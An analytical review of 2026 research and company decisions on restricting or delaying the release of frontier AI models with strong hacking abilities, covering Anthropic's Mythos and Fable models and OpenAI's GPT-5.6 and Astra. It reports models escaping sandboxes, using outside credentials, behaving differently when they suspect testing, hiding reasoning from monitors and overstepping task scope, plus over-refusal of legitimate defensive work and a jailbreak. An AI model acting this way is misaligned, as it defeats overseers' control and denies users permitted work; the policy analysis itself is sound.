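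Five personas played by one model can easily share a mistake. If GPT-5.1 overrates how much a good benchmark score helps a team to test a patch, all five will probably overrate it, and their agreement will look like certainty. The researchers also varied each rate independently, so few draws would have had all the defensive rates too high at once. Shared errors are especially important in patch writing and patch testing, which had the most influence on the results. Landolt and colleagues point to studies in which panels of language models came close to human accuracy in forecasting, but those panels answered questions whose outcomes researchers could later check, and no comparable record exists for weekly progress on a patch.

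The researchers reply that the estimates affect how much a head start protects, not whether it does. This is true mostly because of how they built the game, in which holding the attacker back can only help the defender. A limited window is therefore worse than public release only when the loss from delay exceeds the gain from protection. The researchers could not find public data on that loss, so they set it at 0.05 units a week, a value they chose from the range where a limited window is best. At that rate, a 24-week window loses 1.2 units and gains 3.48. If the weekly loss were above about 0.145 units, the same window would be worse than public release, though a shorter one might still be better.

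The developer in the game also weighs damage to strangers as heavily as its own costs. A real company may not, and Landolt and colleagues accept that such a company could choose too short a window. No attacker in the game can steal the new model, buy access through an approved user or download a rival's equivalent before the window closes. Landolt and colleagues make a good case that equal access can favour attackers when patching is slow, but they do not establish that 24 weeks, or any other period, would be right for a real release.

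### Whom a restriction slows

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from the possibility that attackers get the model another way. It compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by publication of the weights, immediate publication with default safeguards, and immediate publication with almost none. It distinguishes three groups: sophisticated attackers, who can look for substitutes; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders spread across many organisations.

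In Commey's model, when access is restricted, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. A group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average, and λ is the sum of separate rates for theft, leaks, rival releases and independent development. In the paper's illustrative case, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. Commey assumes that the rates stay constant, that each group's search is independent of the others', and that a substitute is either adequate or useless.

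His first proposition is that restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders, in discounted terms, exactly when attackers find substitutes faster. The second gives the capability that an immediate release adds for each group by time *t*:

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

The factor *q* is how useful the model is to that group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to everyone, the illustrative rates give 0.39*q* for sophisticated attackers after one year and 0.50*q* for defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route, gain nearly all of *q*. Publication could therefore help defenders more than sophisticated attackers but help opportunistic attackers most. Different rates can easily reverse the order of attackers and defenders. If defenders find substitutes quickly (λ = 1.5) and attackers find them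 slowly (λ = 0.2), publication adds 0.82*q* for attackers and 0.22*q* for defenders.

The third proposition covers the choice between publication and control. In a simplified version where harm rises in proportion to capability, the advantage of publication is:

advantage = K + (αq/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ)

*K* is publication's advantage over control if attackers have no other route to the capability, and it is often negative. The second term grows with λ, the rate at which attackers find substitutes. It also includes *q*, the AI model's usefulness to sophisticated attackers; α, which converts their capability into harm; and ρ, the discount rate. Publication may overtake control once attackers can find substitutes quickly enough, but this crossover may never occur if publication would also bring a lot of casual misuse or a large permanent loss. The fourth proposition is that the crossover comes earlier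 when defenders become better at helping one another, provided publication widens their effective reach.

The fifth applies directly to *The Oracle's Gambit*. It gives the chance that selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before a window of τ years ends:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders turn access into working protection, and λ is again the attackers' rate. With the illustrative values μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a four-week window succeeds 17% of the time, a 24-week window 58%, and a one-year window 70%. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers fast (λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it would hardly help. A company in that position should focus on speeding up patches.

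Commey then ran a fuller model on 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. In this model, a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate damage. Publication with default safeguards was best in 43.6% of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. It was best in 2.5% of cases when the level of casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter.

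Default safeguards are effective in this model, even though it assumes that skilled attackers remove them, because they still deter casual attackers. The assumption that they deter casual attackers may understate the risk of publication, because once one person has removed the safeguards and posted the result, a casual attacker can download that version as easily as the original.

The rates are still guesses. Commey cites a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. This suggests that restricting a frontier cyber model gains less time than it used to. The analysis does not show how long a particular criminal group would take to get a comparable model working, or how quickly a hospital could use one to protect itself.

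### A release memorandum

Commey proposes that reviewers write a memorandum before a release, with five parts:

- the period over which the decision should hold;
- the groups it affects;
- each group's chance of getting the capability with the restriction and without it;
- the evidence for how well each group can turn access into harm or protection;
- the events that would reopen the decision.

Those events include new foreign model weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users have removed the safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protections. Any of them should prompt a review before the next generation of models. He also wants companies to tie a defender-first window to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. The time elapsed doesn't by itself show whether a head start achieved anything.

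In the invented example, the memorandum would cover 12 weeks and list criminals, the firms they attack and the defenders who get early access. It would state that restriction keeps the capability from criminals for four weeks at most, and give the evidence for the 2-point rise in their success. It would also commit the company to reconsider if the rival launched early or defenders had not shipped their patches by week 4. A critic could then dispute a particular number, and the company could check its forecast afterwards.

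Staff would have to estimate several quantities as rough ranges. Commey lists six that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes, how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work. A rough range is enough to choose between plans if the same plan comes out ahead at every value in it. If the ranking changes within the range, the company knows which quantity to investigate first, and an irreversible release should probably wait for the answer.

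The memorandum has one large gap for a frontier developer, because it covers the people outside the company who might get the model but has no entry for what the company does with the model in the meantime.

### Delay and the risk inside the company

The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in mid-2026, argues that this gap could reverse the comparison. In its scenario, a company withholds a finished model from the public for safety reasons, but its own staff use the model for AI research, and it helps to build a more capable successor. If the first model has harmful goals, or serves only a few people, it can pass this on to the successor. The decisive mistake would then have happened before the company considers releasing a successor powerful enough to seize control.

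A delay also means fewer outsiders know what the best systems can do. Governments and independent researchers have less chance to respond, and the company gains power over everyone else. The post therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Its author would prefer companies to publicly release models that are close to automating AI research before using them for that research.

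The post's author acknowledges weaknesses in the argument. The author thinks that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over the following years, and is likely, though not certain, to be harmful after that. Public release also lets rivals use the model to speed up their own research or train their models on its answers, which the author calls "plausibly the biggest downside". Delaying a public release may also be a step towards delaying internal use. The author is "far from confident" that policies which delay release do net harm.

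A public release would not stop the company from using the model internally, and need not delay it. Staff would use the model to build its successor whether or not the public had access, so the fair comparison is between internal use with public access and internal use without it. Public access might help outsiders notice that the model has harmful goals, but they would be studying the released product and would see little of what the model does inside the company.

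The objection is strongest when a delay is long and research inside the company is fast. Six weeks may be a small gap when models improve slowly, but a large one when companies use their models to help build new ones. The objection is much weaker against a public release that blocks a few dangerous subjects, because outsiders can still study the rest of the model.

Rules on internal use answer the objection more directly than an earlier launch does. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that thieves could steal an unreleased model or employees could misuse it, and that testing before release does little about theft. It recommends testing models before wide internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment and, before staff use a model, check it for scheming, in which a model hides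 its aims from its overseers. One reader of *Beware delaying public deployment* drew the same conclusion from its subtitle, that companies should delay development and internal deployment as well.

Few rules so far require developers to manage the risks of using their models internally. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) sorts companies by how much risk management they require for internal use, from no formal requirements to the same effort as for a public release. Kwon and Casper (2026) find that some AI regulations cover only external deployment, while others exempt research without clearly distinguishing it from everyday internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Anthropic voluntarily limits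 some internal uses of its models.

A company comparing launch plans should state, for each plan, who inside the company may use the model, whether the model may work on its successor, and who monitors it. If those terms are the same under every plan, internal risk depends only on how long the company waits to release the model and what outsiders can learn. A delay with stricter internal limits reduces both internal risk and the risk from release.

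### Who gets into the limited group

Limited access tends to favour large organisations, which have compliance staff, recognised certificates and existing contracts with the developer. Commey expects price and eligibility rules to exclude some defenders. He illustrates this with numbers he chose himself, setting defenders' reach at 0.18 under controlled access, 0.48 with a defender-first window and 1 with open weights. His reasoning is sound, because volunteers who maintain small pieces of software know code that a large security firm may never examine.

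Poor coverage can cancel the benefit of a head start. In the invented example, defenders who halved the attackers' advantage everywhere reduced the later attacks from 13.3 to 6.7. If they protected only half of the targets, 10 attacks would remain. If criminals then moved all their attempts to the unprotected half, the number would return to 13.3, and the small organisations outside the programme would suffer all of those attacks.

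The company also has commercial reasons to keep the group small. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription revenue, customers' dependence and the developer's hold on usage data, whether or not it improves security. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises the worry that calling a model too dangerous to release is excellent marketing. These motives are a reason to have someone outside the sales team choose the participants, but they don't prove that a restriction is unnecessary. Commey adds that commercial motives can also lead a company to publish too much, for example to undercut a competitor's product.

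Publishing a model's weights does not automatically let small organisations use it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run it, which few small organisations own. People can also benefit from a model without having access to it. Commey, like Landolt and colleagues, treats a patch as what protects users. When a browser maker uses early access to fix its product, everyone who installs the update is safer. This works best for widely used software and worst for the ageing custom systems that many hospitals and local governments run.

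A company can make restricted access fairer by choosing participants for the systems they protect rather than for their size. It can reserve places for volunteer maintainers and pay for the work of shipping patches. It also needs a plan for emergencies, because even a large technology company can be shut out. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's response team asked commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Commey suggests that critical organisations keep a vetted open-weight model ready, or that developers create an emergency mode for responders they have already identified.

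## Anthropic's decisions in 2026

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic used most of the alternatives to full release on a single line of models. It gave the first model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. Two months later it offered a model of similar ability to the public with some subjects blocked. In November its chief executive disclosed that it was holding back some launches.

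### A day's review before internal use

Anthropic's first decision was whether to let its own staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely. Early in training, the model seemed likely to have very strong general abilities, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems. According to the model's system card, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide use, to check whether the model behaved as its developers intended. It had never done this for an earlier model. The review went well, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

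A day is enough time to run prepared tests and read the results, but not to find problems that appear once in many thousands of tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* recounts a test in which an early version of Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely), reached the internet without permission, and emailed the supervising researcher to report its success.

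### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a programme to give it to defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undiscovered for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

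The system card's tests show why Anthropic considered this a new level of danger. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, a substantial but unsurprising gain over the 0.67 scored by the company's previous best model, Opus 4.6. The gap was much larger when the models had to turn flaws into attacks. Opus 4.6 exploited flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs, so Anthropic removed those bugs and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still did far better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

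The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, so these successes did not amount to taking over a real user's computer. In tests by outside testers, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. They treated this as a lower bound because the model kept improving when they let it work for longer.

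Anthropic therefore gave only a few partners access to the model, "to prioritize its use for cyber defense". Eleven organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and would charge participants after that, so the restricted model could still earn money.

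Anthropic monitored these partners' cybersecurity work but did not block it, because defenders needed to do things that look like attacks. It kept stronger controls on biology. The partners therefore had a less restricted model for cybersecurity than the public would later get, but not for every field.

According to its documents, Anthropic had considered a public version with some uses blocked. It wrote that it first needed better safeguards against the most dangerous answers and would try them on a less dangerous Opus model. For future public models with strong cyber abilities, it planned to block most work on exploits and any work that is almost always malicious, such as writing computer worms. It also considered how an unrestricted launch would affect at least one danger, and concluded that the catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would remain low even with general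 availability.

The system card has no equivalent conclusion about cybersecurity, the danger that led to the restriction. Its account of the release decision describes the model's abilities and the choice to restrict access, but does not estimate the harm from a public launch or the benefit of giving more defenders access. Outsiders can see why Anthropic rejected full release, but not why it chose about fifty organisations rather than, say, five hundred.

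The restriction gave defenders time to act. In an early update on the programme, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. These results provide little evidence about software whose makers were outside the programme.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compared the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, which he thought was the only earlier model that a developer had initially withheld from the public entirely. OpenAI had acted on a general worry about what fluent machine-written text might do, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger and a list of flaws to support it. Having specific flaws also made the delay easier to use, because a software company can repair a flaw once it knows where the flaw is.

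### A restriction the policy did not require

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The model was the first the company assessed under the new version of that policy.

A critical reader can take the footnote as evidence that the framework had stopped restraining releases. Anthropic had built a model that it considered too dangerous to sell to the public, but its leaders could have approved a public launch without breaking the company's main safety policy. The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and its promises to delay applied only in narrow circumstances.

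A more favourable reading is that Anthropic did more than its policy required. It carried out the required assessment, concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and then restricted the model because of the danger of hacking, which was outside the policy's scope. On this reading, the footnote is there only to prevent readers from mistaking the restriction for a finding that catastrophic risks were high.

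The facts fit both readings, but the critical reading identifies a weakness in the policy. The scaling policy generally uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms as severe as an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic uses a lower threshold for its legal obligations, which includes a billion dollars of damage. A large cyberattack could easily meet the legal threshold without meeting the policy's definition. The favourable reading is good evidence about Anthropic's judgement in April, but it gives outsiders little basis for predicting what the company would do with a similar model under more commercial pressure.

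### What changed by June

Anthropic released one model in two forms on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing. The public got Fable 5, with blocks on cybersecurity and biology, and approved users got Mythos 5. Existing Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 as an upgrade, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

The underlying model was no less dangerous than in April, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as similar in ability to Mythos Preview. The company attributed the change to better safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place". By then Anthropic also had results from a public competition to attack similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. This was broadly the trial on a less dangerous model that it had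 proposed in April.

Anthropic also kept to its statement that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but only literally, because it released a successor to the public instead. It had said openly in the April announcement that its eventual goal was to release such models safely at scale. Glasswing was therefore the first step of a staged release, although Anthropic had not published a date for the next step or a test result that would trigger it.

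The system card for the June models contains much of the evidence needed to compare two of the options, a public launch with the blocks and one without them. But its test results describe versions of the model, and a choice between launches also depends on what people would do with extra time. For instance, the tests could not show whether giving only defenders access for another two months would have prevented more attacks than the public launch caused. Penn's explanation does not address that question either, because confidence in the guardrails is a reason to think the launch acceptable but no reason to think it better than a later one.

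Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic said it was concerned about accelerating AI development, while critics suspected that the aim was to hinder competitors. Anthropic originally planned to hide these blocks, so users would not have known when a weaker model was answering them, but it reversed that decision after AI researchers and developers protested. The change was fairer to honest users, who could now tell whether a poor answer came from Fable 5 or its substitute.

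### The government's order

Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the US government intervened. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that it had received an export control directive on national security grounds. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to The Next Web, the order also covered Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers worldwide.

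The stated concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should prevent. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that researchers at Amazon had found one and that their warnings prompted the order, whereas The Next Web describes a technique published on X on 10 June. Anthropic examined the published technique and said that it produced only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities". It acknowledged that Fable 5 could be jailbroken, but argued that the model's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model and that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant.

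Against this defence, the Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic had judged the same model too dangerous for the public without safeguards, so the danger would return if users could easily remove them. That is correct, but how much the jailbreak mattered depends on what it let users do. Opus 4.8, which was already public, could reproduce known flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5. If the technique gave users only known and minor flaws, it added little to what they could already do. If it had reliably produced new exploits, the government's case would have been much stronger.

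On 15 June, senior Anthropic staff were in Washington negotiating with the Commerce Department. The shutdown was temporary. By August, Anthropic was reporting improvements to Fable 5's biology safeguards, and in September it released Fable 5.1 to the public.

The order was blunter than any restriction Anthropic had chosen for itself. It separated people by nationality, whereas Anthropic's own measures separated requests by subject and customers by what they could prove about their work. Anthropic could not quickly separate its millions of possible users, or even some of its engineers, by nationality, so Americans lost the model too, including defenders Anthropic had already vetted. If the concern was a jailbreak for cyber requests, a narrower remedy might have been to require identity checks for programming work, or to send all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 until Anthropic had fixed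 the problem.

A restriction imposed by the government also has advantages. The government can act on intelligence that the company does not have, and officials lose no sales when they stop a launch. A company can abandon its own restriction whenever competition makes it costly, but it cannot abandon a government order. To get these advantages without shutting down a product already in use, officials need to see the model before it goes on sale. The week before, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to hand over new models 30 days ahead of general release. Fable 5 launched less than 30 days after he signed it, so a 30-day period starting with the order could not have ended before the launch.

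Anthropic opposed the directive and had chosen to keep selling Fable 5 with its existing safeguards. The shutdown is therefore evidence of the government's view of the risk, not of how Anthropic weighs its options.

### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic kept the two-product arrangement for its later versions but adjusted the terms. In September, Fable 5.1 allowed more defensive programming than Fable 5. In October, the company opened its cybersecurity access programme to more applicants and moved the Glasswing members into the programme's highest tier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, extended this approach to biomedical research, where organisations could apply for Mythos through a separate programme.

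Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before. If so, most of the requests it stopped blocking were legitimate, and narrowing the blocks did little to reduce safety.

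Anthropic also began sending blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5, while blocked cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. This let Anthropic give biologists better answers without offering attackers Opus 5's greater skill at writing exploits.

Anthropic offered another option with Mythos 5.2, restricting the task rather than the user. Customers on its enterprise plan could use the model without joining the verification programme, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. This kind of arrangement may most benefit small organisations that can't assemble the paperwork for full access, if they can afford the plan. Its safety depends on how firmly the product limits users to that task and whether they can use it on someone else's code.

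The model itself seemed better behaved than its predecessors. Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and it could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, the 5.2 models also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic said made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect caution when the model suspected it was being tested.

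### The launches held back in November

On 30 November, three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, Amodei published his second essay on slowing AI development. Most headlines were about training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. The company wanted at least six more weeks to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend the delay if progress was too slow.

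The pretraining delay was a decision about how fast to build models, not about who could use them. The delayed model did not yet exist, and access to existing models did not change. The delay may affect later releases by giving safety staff more time. The essay also described three measures that concern the use of finished models.

Anthropic had delayed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also referred to "some model launches", while Scripps News described the pause more broadly, as covering new advanced models. The narrower description fits better with the launch of Fable 5.2 that same month, unless the pause began after it.

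**Internal deployment.** Anthropic had also delayed giving its own staff full access to new model capabilities. Scripps News reported that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had caused what Amodei called "costly delays".

**Capabilities research.** Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research could start as soon as Anthropic had approved the model for internal use. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company regarded the 14-day wait as experimental.

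The release pause lasts until Anthropic meets "a higher standard", but outsiders cannot tell from that phrase when it has done so. Anthropic could have specified a maximum miss rate or a minimum number of days the classifiers must withstand expert attack, since it already measures both.

Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had considered its classifiers good enough for Fable 5.2. Either the models it was now holding back were more dangerous, or the company had raised its standard. As worded, the pause applies only to *general* release, so Anthropic could still give the models to vetted organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview, which would preserve much of the benefit for defenders.

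Amodei rejected the most cautious option, a halt to AI development, as "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to improve its successors. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, which Lotz describes as a small first step towards a speed limit. The shorter wait is understandable for a company whose rivals have no such rule, but if Amodei is right about how long the work takes, 14 days is not enough for the largest advances.

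The two-week research wait partly addresses the objection that a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it to build the next one. In February, Anthropic had reviewed Mythos Preview for only one day before widespread internal use. Two weeks would give testers much more time to find a problem before the model could affect its successors. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a two-week wait now delayed roughly as much progress as a month's wait would have then.

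But the two delays can end at different times. Suppose Anthropic withholds a model from the public for 13 weeks while it improves its classifiers, but its researchers can start using the model to develop its successors after two weeks. The company would then benefit for 11 weeks from a model that outsiders cannot use. To close that gap, Anthropic would have to keep the limit on capabilities research until the release pause ends, or give independent evaluators access to the model during the pause.

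## Decisions at OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026

Anthropic's competitors also restricted or delayed models in 2026. OpenAI offered one family of models first to customers on a government list, released a separate model with its most dangerous abilities blocked, and shelved another. Google limited a new model to vetted defenders for about two weeks, and Meta delayed a launch.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

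OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the US government forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. The family had three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, the mid-range model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI described the models to the government before the launch and planned to offer all three to the public, but officials asked it to start with a smaller release.

OpenAI called the result a "limited preview" for a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations took part. The Next Web (2026) described this as the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list, and cited a Bloomberg report that officials were approving customers one by one. OpenAI's wording could mean that it chose its own partners and told officials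 who they were, whereas in Bloomberg's account officials could veto each one.

TechSpot (2026) reported that the request followed security concerns from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. The administration expected a staggered release to let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models. According to Fortune (2026), Sol had improved most at finding and exploiting software flaws. It was unclear what an organisation had to do to qualify for access.

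OpenAI gave a different reason for agreeing to the preview, calling it "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", though it objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default". It also wrote that it believed in broad access and had spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its own safeguards. OpenAI had apparently judged a full release acceptable. The preview is therefore evidence of how the government saw the risk and of how much OpenAI wanted the government's cooperation, but not evidence that OpenAI preferred a narrower launch on safety grounds.

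OpenAI could have limited Sol to approved partners and sold Terra and Luna to everyone. Instead, the preview covered all three models, even though Terra performed about as well as the company's previous model, GPT-5.5, at half the price. Releasing Terra and Luna would have given most customers a cheaper product straight away, and attackers would probably have gained little except lower prices.

GPT-5.6's system card also covers the danger that a model might hide its reasoning from the people monitoring it. Limiting access to approved customers does little to reduce this danger, because a model can hide its reasoning as easily when the customer is honest as when the customer is a criminal. OpenAI measures how well a model can shape its written reasoning when told to, since a model that can do this might also hide its reasoning. Over 5,000 tokens of reasoning (the word fragments a model reads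 and writes), Sol managed this 1.3% of the time, which is still low but higher than GPT-5.5's 0.4%.

The public got all three models on 9 July, after 13 days. That may have been long enough for agencies to run tests they had already prepared, but it was too short for the partners to find and fix many flaws in widely used software.

### Four weeks of extra work on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made its next major restriction on its own initiative. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that an unfinished model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, although OpenAI said Astra was not involved.

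At this point OpenAI had only preliminary test results. Treating the model as Critical until tests showed otherwise was more cautious than waiting for firmer results before changing anything. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so waiting could have left a dangerous model poorly protected inside the company.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That is true only if "slowing" means slowing work on an unfinished model, as OpenAI did, because Anthropic had already restricted access to the finished Mythos Preview in April for the same reason.

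OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks and, as it later disclosed, did not start its largest planned run until 28 August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Because pausing at such a time might let a rival get ahead, the pause is better evidence of real concern than a statement would be.

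After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and it began releasing the model two days later. By then it had added protections, including stricter isolation, monitoring and encryption of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Encryption and isolation make it harder for someone to steal the model, or for the model to act outside its test environment. They do little to stop paying customers from misusing it, because preventing that requires limits on the product itself.

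### What Astra's customers received

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in the Daybreak programme, on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers would get the model "in the coming days", and that a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest cyber features.

For ordinary customers, OpenAI mainly restricted what Astra would do. They could use it for defensive tasks such as checking code for security flaws, but not for advanced work such as writing exploits. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that trusted Daybreak users would eventually be able to do more complex work. Organisations with Red-tier approval can now get fewer refusals from Astra.

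OpenAI could instead have kept the whole model within Daybreak for several weeks, much as Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April. Defenders would have had a longer head start, but the restriction would have protected them less than Anthropic's did, because by September the public could already buy the comparable Fable 5. Protection therefore depended mainly on Astra's blocks. Attackers gained little from the early public launch if the blocks held, but a head start of a few days would have been almost useless to defenders if attackers found a reliable way around them.

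OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, describes the model as a significant step up in cyber capability and says that OpenAI "significantly strengthened" its protections in response. Like Anthropic's explanation for Fable 5, this is a reason to think the launch was acceptable, but not that it was better than a longer period of vetted access.

The available test scores don't establish how dangerous Astra would be without its blocks. Android Central reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Because 100% is the maximum, Astra may be more capable than ExploitBench can measure. ExploitGym is more useful for comparing Astra with later models because they can still score higher on it.

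Astra's own behaviour was a separate concern. In OpenAI's evaluations, it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions and stay within the scope of its task. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that its written reasoning was also harder to monitor. A model needs less supervision if it oversteps less often, but when its reasoning is harder to monitor, staff will find it harder to tell whether it is following its instructions or only appearing to.

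### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. If told to test one server, for example, such a model might start probing another.

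Restrictions that work against malicious users are much weaker against a model that oversteps its instructions. Checking a customer's identity and employment history reveals nothing about what the model will do. Vetted access would still reduce the number of incidents, but only because fewer people would be using the model. Suppose it oversteps its instructions once in every 10,000 tasks. There would be about 1,000 incidents a day if the public gave it 10 million tasks a day, and about 10 if vetted organisations gave it 100,000, however trustworthy their staff were. Some of those 10 could be unusually damaging, because vetted organisations often run critical systems and may use versions that refuse fewer requests.

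A developer can address the fault directly by limiting what the model can reach, pausing it at intervals for human approval, retraining it, or offering a different model. Limiting its tools or pausing it for approval would hamper long unattended work. Shelving the release avoids these compromises for the public, but staff who keep using the model internally are still exposed to the fault.

Days later OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which may have served customers who had expected Astra. The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI chose Sol as a substitute, because OpenAI sells models in several sizes and could have planned both launches months before. Showing that would require evidence about the decision itself, such as a change to Sol's launch date or abilities after Astra failed its tests.

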